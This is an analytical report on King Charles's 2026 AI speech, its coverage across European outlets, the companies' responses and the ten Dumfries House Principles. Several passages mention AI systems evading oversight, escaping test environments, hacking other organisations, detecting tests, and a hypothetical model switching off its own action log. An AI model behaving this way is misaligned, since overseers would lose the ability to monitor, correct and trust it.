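| Stan | 17 September, 5:32 pm | Direct quotation, in pieces |
| RT | 18 September, 3:42 am | Paraphrase in Spanish |

The AP story does not have the line either. Chan quotes the King calling AI "deeply concerning" and then quotes "existential dangers", skipping the two sentences in between, one on saving life and one on taking it. This omission is hardly evidence against the remark. The headline on the Reuters report in The Express Tribune also uses "existential dangers", which comes from the sentence after the one about taking life, so it doesn't settle whether the King made the remark.

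O'Sullivan and Stan agree on every word they both quote, but they were probably copying the same Palace text, so the match is better evidence of careful copying than of two people hearing the same thing. The King could have changed a word as he read, but a reporter would probably have noticed if he had added or dropped a whole warning. The line also comes from the public part of the day, so it doesn't depend on a guest's memory of the private talks.

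### From a warning to a fear

The statement "The King fears that AI could take human life" differs from what he said in a few ways. Most importantly, it leaves out AI's creators, whose warning the King was reporting. RT kept this attribution but dropped "increasingly" and replaced the King's "perhaps even" with the firmer "to the point of".

The word "human" is also an addition. The King said "take life", just after praising AI's capacity to "improve and save life" in medicine. He almost certainly meant people, so the addition doesn't distort his meaning.

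The word "fear" is harder to judge. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kong Charles ba KI-ledere ta grep for å unngå katastrofe*, a Norwegian news agency story, uses it for a nearby remark, reporting that the King "frykter" (fears) that AI could become an existential threat. He didn't use the word in the passage O'Sullivan quotes. But he had just called AI's development "deeply concerning", and after the warning he began his next sentence with "In this regard" and went on to speak of urgency, so he probably didn't think the creators were exaggerating. "Fears" is therefore a reasonable description of his attitude, provided the reader is also told that the warning came from the creators.

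The King was reporting what the builders of AI think, so the concern carries as much weight as their judgement does. He has no special knowledge of what AI can do, so a prediction of his own would have shown his views but very little about AI.

Teknisk Ukeblad mentions critics who suspect AI companies of issuing such warnings to serve their own interests. The companies may want new rules that lock in a lead for some of them, or an excuse to slow down their enormous investments. Both motives are plausible for a chief executive, but less so for Jacob Coxon, who warned of human extinction while giving up a job at one of those companies. A self-interested warning can still be true, and people who play down the danger also have interests, including Jensen Huang, who sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold.

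It is sensible to discount the warnings somewhat and then look at the evidence for each danger. The King's phrase covers at least three, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. For example, a soldier might launch a drone towards a valley where the enemy keeps its tanks. If the soldier watches the video and presses a button to fire, the drone is remotely controlled, however advanced its software is. If the drone searches the valley, matches a shape to its stored images of tanks and strikes without a person's approval, it is autonomous. It could misidentify a tractor as a tank, and the soldier might not know what it hit until afterwards.

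The drone was built to kill and an army sent it to do so, so this is not the loss of control that worries AI researchers. Critics object that software may mistake civilians for soldiers and that it is unclear who is responsible when it does. Many people also believe that no machine should decide to kill a person. Supporters reply that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and that it might one day make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier.

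Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but none existed when the King spoke. A group of government experts had been drafting elements of a possible agreement and was due to report them to a conference of the convention's members in November 2026.

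The group works by consensus, so one country can block agreement. In late 2025 more than 150 countries backed a General Assembly resolution urging the group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution is not binding, and a treaty without the countries that build the most advanced weapons would have limited effect, though it might still make those weapons less acceptable. Even a good result in November would most likely have only allowed negotiations to start, with a treaty still years away.

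### People who use AI to kill

In this scenario, a person uses an AI system to help kill people. Specialists worry most about biological weapons, because a contagious disease can kill far more people than the attacker could reach directly.

Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment, practical skill and knowledge. An AI system cannot supply the materials, but it might supply some of the knowledge. It might also help with the skill by working out why an attempt failed, which used to require an experienced colleague. The danger therefore depends on how much the system adds to what a person could have found or done without it. It might add little for a trained biologist but a lot for a determined beginner, and there are many more beginners.

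The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how uncertain this risk is. Several companies released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though the tests did not show that they would. A test can show that a model answers hard questions about viruses, but nobody can ethically run the full experiment, in which beginners try to make a weapon with and without the model's help. The companies added the safeguards as a precaution, without the result of such an experiment.

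Such safeguards do nothing about a model whose weights are free for anyone to download and alter.

### Systems that cause deaths nobody wanted

An AI system could also cause deaths without malice and against the wishes of the people running it. Suppose an electricity company tells an AI agent to prevent a blackout during a heatwave. The agent cuts off a district that uses a lot of power at night, where some residents depend on breathing machines at home. The company would have forbidden this if anyone had thought of it, or if the agent had asked.

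An engineer might call that a fairly ordinary design fault. Badly designed machines have killed people for as long as machines have existed, and companies usually find the fault and fix it. The problem is much worse if the agent has also learned that engineers interfere with its work, and so hides what it is doing from them.

The best recent evidence is OpenAI's six incidents, and Chan mentions no deaths or injuries in any of them. They show that models already do some of what the electricity example describes, such as evading oversight, but in settings where it did little damage. They don't show that a model would behave the same way when lives were at stake, or that it would succeed. Much depends on what people connect these systems to, since a model that evades oversight is a nuisance when it is editing files but could kill people if it runs a power grid.

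### Which danger the words fit

Autonomous weapons fit the King's wording worst. He said that AI "risks developing" a capacity to take life, which suggests an unintended result, but armies order weapons that kill on purpose. "Perhaps even" would also be an odd way to introduce a capacity that already existed. For decades, navies had owned warship guns that could pick out and shoot down incoming missiles unaided.

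The setting also suggests that the King was not referring to weapons. Governments set the rules for weapons, and most of the guests ran or represented companies. He is head of Britain's armed forces, so a public remark about which weapons are acceptable would have drawn him into a negotiation in which his own ministers had a position to defend. He may have had weapons partly in mind, but nothing in the quoted passage requires that reading.

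Taken alone, the sentence best fits a system that causes deaths nobody wanted, because it describes AI itself as developing the capacity and mentions no human wrongdoer. This reading also fits the warnings the King was citing. O'Sullivan places the meeting after fears among AI industry insiders about the technology "killing all humans", a phrase people don't usually use about a criminal misusing a chatbot. RT follows the sentence with Dario Amodei's call to slow down in case the technology gets out of control.

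The King's next sentence, about the "wrong hands", points instead to people who use AI to kill, and the words "In this regard" link it to the warning. A model that could explain how to make a deadly virus would also have a capacity to take life, as a poison does, even if it never did anything on its own.

The King, or whoever helped him with the speech, probably moved from loss of control to misuse without noticing or minding the change. Misuse was also an easier subject for a king, because nobody at Dumfries House would defend it. On that reading, his words give some support to headlines about machines that might kill people by themselves and to headlines about terrorists, but almost none to headlines about killer robots on the battlefield.

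It is unclear from the reported remarks how many lives the King had in mind. The phrase "take life" covers both a badly run power grid that might kill a dozen people and an engineered disease that might kill millions. Within a sentence he had moved on to "existential dangers". Most ways AI might kill people would fall far short of that, and a government could reasonably treat them as it treats unsafe cars or medicines, with testing, inspections and compensation. Those methods rely on learning from the first accidents, so they would not help if the very first accident threatened everyone.

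## How news outlets across Europe reported the remarks

Most people who came across the King's speech saw a headline and perhaps the first lines of a story, and many read it in a language other than English. Nearly all the outlets relied on the same Palace text, directly or through an agency, so their reports differ mainly in what editors put first and how they shortened the text. Most of the changes in meaning happened in English, before translation.

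On the day of the speech, the German business news agency dpa-AFX published *König Charles warnt vor Missbrauch von KI-Systemen* ("King Charles warns of misuse of AI systems", 2026). Euronews' *King Charles urges tech bosses to keep AI under human control* (2026) appeared that evening, with a headline about control of AI rather than misuse. IBTimes UK's *King Charles Warns AI Bosses of 'Existential Dangers' as He Demands Control* (2026) followed on Friday morning. On Monday, The Messenger, an English-language newspaper in Georgia, published Kopaleishvili's *King Charles Warns Against AI's Looming Implications* (2026).

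The table sets these four beside five other reports, with English translations in brackets.

| Outlet | Country or language | Headline | Main quotation or paraphrase | Danger stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Sullivan, FutureScot | Scotland | King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence… | "existential dangers of such technologies falling into the wrong hands" | AI itself in the headline, misuse in the quotation |
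| Stan, The Next Web | Founded in the Netherlands, in English | King Charles asks AI chiefs to keep the technology under human control | "anxiously seeking your reassurance" | Loss of control |
| Euronews | Pan-European, in many languages | King Charles urges tech bosses to keep AI under human control | None in the headline | Loss of control |
| dpa-AFX | Germany | König Charles warnt vor Missbrauch von KI-Systemen | "existenziellen Gefahren" (existential dangers) | Misuse |
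| IBTimes UK | Britain | King Charles Warns AI Bosses of 'Existential Dangers' as He Demands Control… | The end of the King's question about control | Too little control |
| Conti | Italian | Intelligenza artificiale, l'allarme di Re Carlo III (Artificial intelligence, King Charles III's alarm) | On keeping control of humanity's destiny | Loss of control |
| Teknisk Ukeblad | Norway | Kong Charles ba KI-ledere ta grep for å unngå katastrofe (King Charles asked AI leaders to act to avoid catastrophe) | The King "frykter" (fears) that AI could become an existential threat | AI itself |
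| RT | Russia, in Spanish | Profundamente preocupante… (Deeply concerning…) | AI might become capable of ending lives | Deaths caused by AI |
| Kopaleishvili, The Messenger | Georgia, in English | King Charles Warns Against AI's Looming Implications | "both intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" | Poor governance, then misuse |

### Before and after the speech

The King spoke in the afternoon, according to dpa-AFX, so the stories published that morning were previews. Stanciuc wrote in the future tense at 11:35 am British time, quoting the celebrity magazine Hello! and Reuters, which had the Palace's extracts. The web addresses of both outlets' stories refer to protecting humanity. Stanciuc's quotations include the line about decisions at "this formative time", so that line is the King's own and not a summary by the Palace's web editors. They also include the request for reassurance,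 but end it at "destiny", without "or our souls".

Conti's early-afternoon story, which described the King as sounding the alarm, was probably also published before he spoke. Reuters' photograph of him walking to the meeting with Jensen Huang is time-stamped about an hour later, and agencies send out such pictures quickly.

By evening the headlines had changed, and "existential dangers" was now the most common phrase. The Singapore broadcaster CNA published its story at 9:33 am British time and updated it at 5:51 pm. By then it had the same Reuters headline as The Express Tribune. The same link probably led to a preview in the morning, but by night it led to a report of the speech.

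The change is easier to follow in The Next Web because it published separate stories. Early in September, it wrote that the King did "not intend to tell them what he thinks". On the morning of the meeting, it reported in Stanciuc's headline that he was about to tell AI leaders to keep the technology "in the service of humanity". That evening, it reported in Stan's headline that he was asking AI chiefs to keep it "under human control". These are different requests, since a company could have perfect control of its AI system and use it only for its own profit.

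Previews can be wrong because a speaker may change the text, and they depend on which extracts a press office chooses. The morning's quotations were mostly about humanity's future and AI's proper purpose. The lines about taking life and AI in the wrong hands became prominent only once reporters had the full speech.

### Many copies of a few accounts

A search for the King's remarks brings up dozens of pages that agree with each other. Much of that agreement is copying, which is how news agencies are supposed to work. The reports trace back to a handful of suppliers:

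- Reuters wrote the story in The Express Tribune and on CNA's page, and supplied Stanciuc with extracts.
- AP wrote the story that ABC News and Scripps News published, most of the article in Fortune, and part of what Kopaleishvili reported.
- The German agency dpa-AFX wrote the story on FinanzNachrichten.de, a site for investors, and a Norwegian agency wrote the one in Teknisk Ukeblad.
- Stan and RT linked to the Palace's text of the speech, and Stan took the number of participants from Bloomberg.

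It is less certain whether Euronews used the AP story. Its own reporter, Harry Bligh, wrote its article, and the summary says that Britain has a significant role in AI safety but that the United States and China dominate the industry. The AP story includes a similar point, but it is a fairly common one that Bligh may have made independently. Either way, the English article and its French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Turkish and Hungarian versions count as one report.

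Kopaleishvili cites both AP and a Buckingham Palace release, but the two are not independent sources, because AP was quoting a speech that the Palace had published. The release also explains some of O'Sullivan's wording. O'Sullivan quotes the meeting's aim to "benefit society, strengthen local communities, and improve lives" without attribution, and Kopaleishvili attributes the same aims to the release.

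The photographs also have a common origin. Fortune credits its picture to Jonathan Brady of PA, Britain's national news agency, who was working as a pool photographer, taking pictures for all the outlets. The Express Tribune credits a picture of the King and Huang to Reuters, and Scripps News has a similar one from AP. Both captions list "thought leaders" among the guests and use identical words to describe the meeting's aim, which was to work out how to develop and use AI for society's benefit. The two agencies are unlikely to have come up with the same wording separately.

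Small differences in the quotations are more informative than agreement, because outlets that share an unusual wording probably used the same source. Kopaleishvili quotes the King as saying "I suppose we might readily agree", while O'Sullivan has "Ladies and Gentlemen, we might readily agree". Like AP's extra "then" in the question about control, "I suppose" might come from the King's delivery or from a second version of the text. Such small additions hardly change his meaning and are weak evidence for either explanation.

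Ten reports are barely better evidence of the speech's wording than one accurate copy of the Palace's text. Reporters also added facts that were not in that text. Reuters, for example, named Anthropic's representative, and CNN reported that the King left early. A second outlet that had independently established either fact would have confirmed it.

### Misuse or human control

dpa-AFX opened its story with the King's warning of "existential dangers" in the misuse of AI systems. This fairly summarises the sentence in which he used the phrase, which was about AI "falling into the wrong hands". Reuters opened its story the same way.

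Euronews referred to human control in its headline and used a firmer title for shared links, in which the King "says AI must be kept under human control". That wording follows from his next sentence, the question about "sufficient means of control", and from his remarks about humanity's destiny, but he never spoke of human control in the passages that reporters quoted. Means of control could include locks, laws and customer checks that keep AI away from criminals, while "human control" suggests a concern about machines that people can no longer direct.

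Stan had used the same phrase in a headline 45 minutes earlier, and the summary of Gioino's article for Fortune also has it. They may all have arrived at it independently, because the week's news was full of stories about machines escaping human control. As background to the meeting, the AP story that Gioino adapted describes a debate over whether AI will soon be "beyond the ability of humans to rein it in". AP's own summary, on ABC News, says only that the King urged AI leaders to keep AI "under control".

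The emphasis differed by newsroom rather than by country. Reuters and dpa-AFX put misuse first, while AP's summary, Euronews and The Next Web put human control first. Euronews also published its story in German, with human control in the headline, so German readers could find both versions on the same evening. None of this is evidence about public opinion in any country.

Kopaleishvili turns the King's single point into two, that "improper governance" of AI could lead humanity into existential dangers and that people with bad intentions could use the technology in catastrophic ways. The King did not mention governance in that sentence. The change is quite large, because improper governance need not involve terrorists. Kopaleishvili's version may still be close to what the King thought, since he went on to ask for principles and international cooperation.

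Of the two main versions, dpa-AFX's better conveys what the King called an existential danger, while Euronews' better conveys what he wanted done about it. An editor could have covered both with "King warns of AI in wrong hands and asks for means of control", which is only two words longer than Euronews' headline.

### From a question to a demand

In AP's version, the King's question about control began "Surely, then". Gioino's headline dropped those words and the question mark, turning the question into a statement. The headline reflects his opinion reasonably well, but he spoke more carefully than it suggests.

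IBTimes UK changed the remarks much more. Its headline says the King "Demands Control" and puts only the last six words of his question in quotation marks. The King had said "we", which put him and his guests on the same side of the problem, but the headline has him giving orders to "AI Bosses". It also drops "sufficient means of", so a reader who took it literally could think he wanted to control AI himself. The subheading is milder and says that he "urged" innovation to stay centred on human safety and control, but many people would have read only the headline.

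A subheading in The Express Tribune has another variation, with Charles calling for controls "before it is too late". He said "all too late", and the story quotes him correctly a few lines down. Dropping "all" hardly matters, but changing "control" to "controls" matters more, because controls are usually rules and restrictions, such as export controls, while control is the power to direct something. Reuters' opening sentence avoids the problem by using the vaguer word "safeguards".

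None of these editors invented a quotation. They had only a few words for each headline, and a rhetorical question with a soft opening is hard to fit into that space. The safest solution was to use a verb such as "asks" or "urges" and leave out the quotation marks, as Euronews did.

### Chiefs, bosses and CEOs

Scripps News, an American broadcaster, ran Chan's AP story with a summary in which the King "sat down with the CEOs" of some of the world's most powerful AI companies. Huang was the only chief executive among the four large companies' representatives at Dumfries House. OpenAI sent its finance chief, Sarah Friar.

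Stan's "AI chiefs" is easier to defend, because Friar is a chief financial officer and Cuéllar is a chief global affairs officer. But readers will probably take it to mean the people who run the companies, and may assume that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were there. "Bosses", which Euronews and IBTimes UK both used, has the same weakness. Reuters used the vaguer term "AI leaders", which is accurate.

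The error matters because it affects how to read Stan's report that the executives made no public commitments. Silence from four chief executives might have looked like a refusal. A finance chief or a head of external affairs would normally need approval before committing a company to slower development or outside testing, so their silence is weaker evidence of what the companies wanted.

American outlets also made the King sound more powerful than he was. In the summary of Gioino's article, the King "summoned" the company leaders, though he had only invited them. Gioino also writes that "not everyone in the room" shared the concern about AI and gives President Trump as the first example, but Trump wasn't there. Scripps News asked its readers whether AI development should slow down, which was the main question that week, though the King hadn't raised it.

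### "Control" and "existential" in translation

Euronews is useful for checking translation because its language versions start from the same story. The headlines below come from its web addresses, with accents and punctuation restored, so the wording on the pages may differ slightly.

| Language | Headline | Literal English |
|---|---|---|
| French | Charles III appelle les patrons de la tech à garder l'IA sous contrôle humain | Charles III calls on tech bosses to keep AI under human control |
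| German | König Charles mahnt Tech-Konzerne: KI soll unter menschlicher Kontrolle bleiben | King Charles admonishes tech corporations: AI should stay under human control |
| Italian | Re Carlo chiede ai leader tecnologici di mantenere l'IA sotto controllo umano | King Charles asks technology leaders to keep AI under human control |
| Spanish | Carlos III insta a los líderes tecnológicos a mantener la IA bajo control humano | Charles III urges technology leaders to keep AI under human control |
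| Portuguese | Rei Carlos apela aos líderes tecnológicos para manterem a IA sob controlo humano | King Charles appeals to technology leaders to keep AI under human control |
| Polish | Król Karol wzywa szefów technologii do utrzymania ludzkiej kontroli nad AI | King Charles calls on technology bosses to maintain human control over AI |
| Turkish | Kral Charles'tan teknoloji devlerine çağrı: Yapay zeka insanda kalsın | King Charles' call to technology giants: let AI stay with humans |
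| Hungarian | III. Károly király arra kéri a technológiai vezetőket, tartsák az MI-t emberi kézben | King Charles III asks technology leaders to keep AI in human hands |

None of the eight outlets described the King as demanding anything. The sternest verb is the German *mahnen*, which means to remind someone seriously of a duty. The related noun, *Mahnung*, is used for a reminder about an unpaid bill. The verb fits a monarch's right to warn fairly well. Several translators avoided the trouble with "bosses" by writing "leaders", "corporations" or "giants".

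"Control" is trickier, because *contrôle*, *Kontrolle*, *controllo* and *kontrola* are also everyday words for a check. On a French train, for example, a *contrôle* is a ticket inspection. "Contrôle humain" could therefore mean only that people check what an AI system does, not that they can direct or stop it. It is also the French term for "human oversight" in the European Union's AI Act, which requires such oversight for high-risk systems and includes in it the ability to step in and stop them. A French reader who knows the law might think the King was asking for something that Europe already requires.

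The words around "control" make its meaning mostly clear. "Sous contrôle" and "unter Kontrolle", like "under control", normally describe a situation that someone has mastered, and the Polish headline refers to control "over" AI. The meaning may have shifted, but only slightly.

Hungarian and Turkish readers got a different message. The Hungarian headline used "in human hands", which is a natural way to say in Hungarian that people should stay in charge and reads better than a literal translation would. But the King said he was worried about AI in the wrong hands, which could include a terrorist's. A company could therefore keep AI in human hands and still leave that danger in place. The Turkish headline has the same problem.

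"Existential" was less of a problem. The German *existenziell* can refer to a threat to someone's livelihood as well as to life, so a reader of FinanzNachrichten.de might briefly think of bankruptcies. But the phrase is in quotation marks and comes from a king talking about catastrophe, which should correct that impression. The English word can also be misread, since people now use it for lesser setbacks such as a bad sales quarter or a lost football season.

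Leaving out the end of the King's phrase, about AI falling into the wrong hands, changed his meaning more. Teknisk Ukeblad reported his fear that AI could become an existential threat, which makes the technology itself the threat. The change was not limited to translations, since O'Sullivan's English headline also refers to "existential dangers" posed by AI itself.

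## The companies' replies and the ten principles of December 2026

Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke after the King at Dumfries House and gave the clearest public reply of the day. The King had asked for international consensus on safety, but Huang put the responsibility on individual companies. Chan quotes him as saying that when a product "is not safe enough, we should hold it back and keep engineering". He added that "we've always done that", though "we" could mean Nvidia or the whole industry.

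The rest of his remarks were more cheerful. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), from Ghana's New Statesman newspaper, not the London magazine, quotes him urging the guests to "lead with responsible optimism" and to open AI to more people. Because rivals carry on when one company holds back a faulty product, Huang could promise caution and still oppose the coordinated slowdown that Dario Amodei wanted.

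Stan reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a few years away. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though definitions vary, so the forecast depends partly on which one Hassabis meant. If he is right, there is little time to negotiate a treaty. Diplomats in Geneva had already spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons without agreeing on one.

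OpenAI's Sarah Friar called for joint work on safety, according to Stan. Her position is closer to the King's request than to Huang's answer, though rival companies can share test methods and incident reports without slowing down.

Much less is known about the other two. Chan lists Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, among those present but does not quote him. Anthropic's known public contribution is Tino Cuéllar's remark to City AM about being honoured to take part. Amodei had made the week's most discussed proposal, and it would be useful to know whether Cuéllar pressed it on Huang in the private session.

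### Whether anyone made a commitment

Stan's article states that the executives "did not publicly commit to any changes". The short description shown with shared links goes further: "No commitments were made." Outsiders can check only the first claim, and it is accurate. A company's promise to delay a model would have been the day's biggest story, and nobody reported one.

According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the guests considered in September whether they could jointly champion a set of principles, and confidential discussions continued through the autumn. Some of them must have agreed, that day or soon afterwards, to keep talking, which committed them to more meetings but not to changing a product.

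### Whether a company can check its own work

Huang's position has considerable merit. A company's engineers know their system better than any outsider, and they can test it every day and act on a bad result the same day. An international body would first have to agree on what counts as dangerous and then recruit people able to recognise it, many of them from the same companies. One country could block the agreement, or sign it and ignore it. A company that sells something harmful also loses customers and may end up in court, so it has its own reasons to be careful.

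This works well for most products, including Nvidia's. A faulty chip usually gives the same wrong answer on the test bench as in a customer's computer. An AI model may behave well in a test and badly in use, because users ask it for things the testers never thought of, or because it can detect that it is being tested.

The first argument for consensus is that more companies mean more chances for a dangerous mistake. Suppose ten companies test conscientiously, and each has a 2% chance in a given year of wrongly approving a model that could cause a catastrophe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. These figures are invented, and real companies might well share blind spots. But the public is exposed to the mistakes of whichever company is least careful or least lucky, and the other nine can't prevent them by testing their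 own models better.

The incentives also differ from those for ordinary products. The company that releases a model keeps the revenue, but most victims of a catastrophe would be people who were never its customers, and no court could make it pay for all the damage. A company also finds it easier to accept an uncertain test result when a rival is about to launch.

Huang's rule has another gap, because he was talking about products. In the cases CNN reported, agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations during testing, and a company can't prevent that kind of harm by holding back a release.

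Self-testing also relies on trust. The New Statesman reports that Jack Reed, a US senator, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that Huang could not be trusted to tell the truth. One politician's accusation is not evidence about Nvidia's testing, but it suggests that a company's own assurances may do little to persuade people who already distrust it.

Nobody at Dumfries House would have disputed that companies should hold back unsafe products. That rule and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for ordinary faults, but they are not enough for a danger that crosses borders and cannot be undone. The King had the stronger argument on this point. Consensus need not mean a treaty signed by every country, though. A common set of tests run by outsiders would provide some of the missing protection.

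The United States had begun to move that way by December. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the White House's AI task force and the companies had agreed deadlines for commitments made in September. The companies were to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation by 31 December, and to set up internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. Reuters listed Nvidia among the six companies, so Huang's own company had accepted some outside checking. LaCasse notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

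### How Ditchley drafted the principles

The Ditchley Foundation ran both the September discussion and the talks that followed, and published the result on 4 December as the Dumfries House Principles. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, writes that Ditchley developed the text in confidential talks with participants. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which company asked for which words, or what the group left out.

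The King marked the publication with a reception at Buckingham Palace for the people who had worked on the text. Ditchley named six companies whose staff had taken part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Others came from government, universities and charities. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, credited the King's "unique convening power" with making the gathering possible. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told AP it was possible because there is "a certain sort of cachet" in going to Buckingham Palace and because Britain is not competing with the United States and China for the lead.

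All six companies that Ditchley named are American or, like DeepMind, American-owned. Ditchley also mentioned "other major technology companies" without naming them, so a Chinese company may have taken part. Ditchley included Chinese participants in a similar discussion it held with Berkeley before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Without Chinese participants, the principles fall some way short of the international consensus the King had asked for.

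### The ten principles

Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) and The New Statesman print the same ten headings. The right-hand column gives an invented example of a decision each principle might affect.

| | Principle | A decision it might affect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is an essential engine of human progress | Whether a health service pays for AI drug research |
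| 2 | Prudence at the frontier is common sense | When to release a model more capable than any before it |
| 3 | AI must serve human beings and the environment | Where to build a data centre |
| 4 | Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable | Who can overrule the head of an AI company |
| 5 | Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate | Who answers for an AI system's advice on releasing a prisoner |
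| 6 | The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital | How to test a delivery robot |
| 7 | AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design | Whether a chatbot has to admit that it is one |
| 8 | The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly | Who pays for new power lines |
| 9 | AI can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity | Whether to retrain call-centre staff or dismiss them |
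| 10 | AI "can and should expand the benefits of education" for young and disadvantaged people | Which schools get AI tutors first |

Hardly anyone would object to most of these principles. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that each comes with "practical implications". One is a right to appeal to a human over the most serious decisions involving AI, for example in medicine, the courts, schools or security. Others concern protecting children and vulnerable adults from manipulation by AI. The drafters also warned that building data centres without involving local communities may be politically as well as environmentally unsustainable.

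The right of appeal could do some good. In the imagined welfare department that gradually handed its decisions to AI, the damage was done once no official could judge a claim unaided. A department that has to hear appeals must keep some officials who can, and a minister would find it harder to cut them if citizens were using them every week. Appeals would help only if these officials judged the claims themselves instead of reading out the system's reasons.

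None of the ten headings contains the word "control", although the King had asked for "sufficient means of control". The nearest is the fifth, on accountability, which several reporters treated as the same thing. AP summarised it as saying that humans must always be in control of the technology because the "stakes are ultimate", but the heading covers only accountability, and only "where" the stakes are ultimate. A driver who skipped a service may be accountable for a crash caused by failed brakes, even though the driver could no longer control the car. People are mostly held to account after the event, and the prospect of this gives them a reason to be careful beforehand. After an existential disaster, there might be nobody left to hold anyone to account.

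According to AP, the text still refers to "potential existential risks", which developers must address. But the headings don't mention the speed of development, the issue that had divided the industry in September. "Prudence at the frontier" may be all of the slowdown debate that a group with members from both Nvidia and Anthropic could agree to keep.

### Who endorsed them

Reporters disagree on whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, and The New Statesman reports that the companies agreed to the principles. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* repeats the newsletter AI Weekly's account that no company formally signed and that royal sources spoke only of "voluntary support".

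AI Weekly's account is more likely to be right. Ditchley would probably have announced any signatures it had collected. Its statement mentions only company employees who contributed to the text, and their contributions don't commit their employers to it.

Several people endorsed the principles by name. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed them on the company's behalf. Hassabis called them an "important initiative", and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, called them "timely". Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said it was up to engineers to put them into practice by testing and monitoring systems and being ready to intervene. The King's Foundation, the charity that had lent the house, welcomed them in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*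 (D'Cruz, 2026).

The principles are not binding, although LaCasse calls this unclear. Ditchley said that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system" and that they offer values and limits people can use to judge their choices. Thesis9 found no penalties in them and no body to check whether companies comply.

### A model that fails a safety test

Suppose a company is about to release its most capable model yet. In a safety test, the model switches off the log that records its actions in 6 of 2,000 trial runs. The company expects customers to run the model a million times a day, so at the same rate it would hide its actions this way 3,000 times a day. A rival plans to launch a similar model in three weeks.

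The second principle, "prudence at the frontier", excludes only the most reckless choice, which is to release the model to everyone and ignore the test. The head of safety thinks prudence means waiting until engineers have fixed the fault. The head of sales thinks it would be prudent to start with fifty trusted customers and watch closely. The chief executive argues that releasing the company's model before the rival's is prudent for the world, because the rival's may be less safe. All three can appeal to the principle in good faith, and the chief executive can also cite the first principle, since the model might speed up medical research.

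Huang's rule from September is firmer here, because under it a product that isn't safe enough stays in the laboratory. But the company still decides what is safe enough.

The seventh principle gives more guidance. A model that switches off its own log is plainly not "transparent by design", so the company should not release it as it stands. If engineers retrain the model and it passes all 2,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, by a common statistical rule of thumb. That would mean 1,500 hidden sessions a day. It is unclear whether that counts as transparent, because the principle sets no numerical limit.

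KBY Technologies makes this criticism in general terms, arguing that almost any product could meet the seventh principle because nobody has said what the test is. "Almost any" slightly overstates the problem, since the model in the example fails before retraining. A regulator could settle the matter, as the principle can't, by setting a maximum rate and deciding who carries out the test. A maximum of 1 in 100,000, for example, would take about 300,000 clean runs to establish with reasonable confidence.

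### What the King said in December

The King told the reception that the issue of responsible AI development had become "even more acute" since September, according to *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. He said the principles reflected an understanding that technological progress and human values "are not opposing forces". He said this placed obligations on everyone, that the "decisions will remain ours; the consequences will remain ours", and concluded that the future "will remain ours to shape".

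At Dumfries House in September, the King passed on other people's wish for reassurance that humanity would not lose control of its destiny. A headline reported this as his own promise that "We will not lose control of our destiny". It would have been a fairer summary of his December speech, in which he came close to giving that reassurance himself.

Still, he had just spoken of obligations, so he more likely meant it as a reminder to his listeners that they could not blame a machine for what they chose to do with it than as a forecast. On that reading, the line about consequences is true whatever happens, because people will have to live with the results of AI even if they no longer direct it. The line about decisions may not stay true. The anxious public he described in his September speech wanted to know whether decisions would remain with people, and nothing in the eleven weeks since had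 settled that question.

In September the King spoke of "your reassurance" and told AI executives what their task was, but in December he placed the obligations on "all of us", governments as well as companies. That was reasonable with the prime minister in the room, though any one company can more easily neglect a duty that everyone shares.

The King was firmer about urgency than in September, when he had described "considering" the dangers as urgent. He now hoped for "the more rapid and practical implementation of these principles", with "little time to lose". He did not say what implementing them would involve.

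The King again called humanity sacred, this time "as part of nature", and returned to the idea of harmony. AP's December story dates his remark about innovation and "the wider systems upon which we all depend" to the September meeting. Thesis9 reports that he said the principles could never be the final word. LaCasse quotes him on the "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" behind them, but he did not say who had disagreed or about what.

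### Critics, supporters and the prime minister

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, thought the principles were welcome but not enough. He heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to The New Statesman and Thesis9, he cited recent cyber-attacks, and warnings that AI could soon break the encryption that protects data online, as evidence that companies could not go on as if they alone decided what happens. He thought governments had been courting these companies with incentives while the companies warned of existential risks from their own products, and that it was time to take those warnings seriously.

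Russell objects more to who is in charge than to the wording of the principles, so better wording wouldn't resolve the objection. The companies helped write the principles and will judge for themselves whether they are following them.

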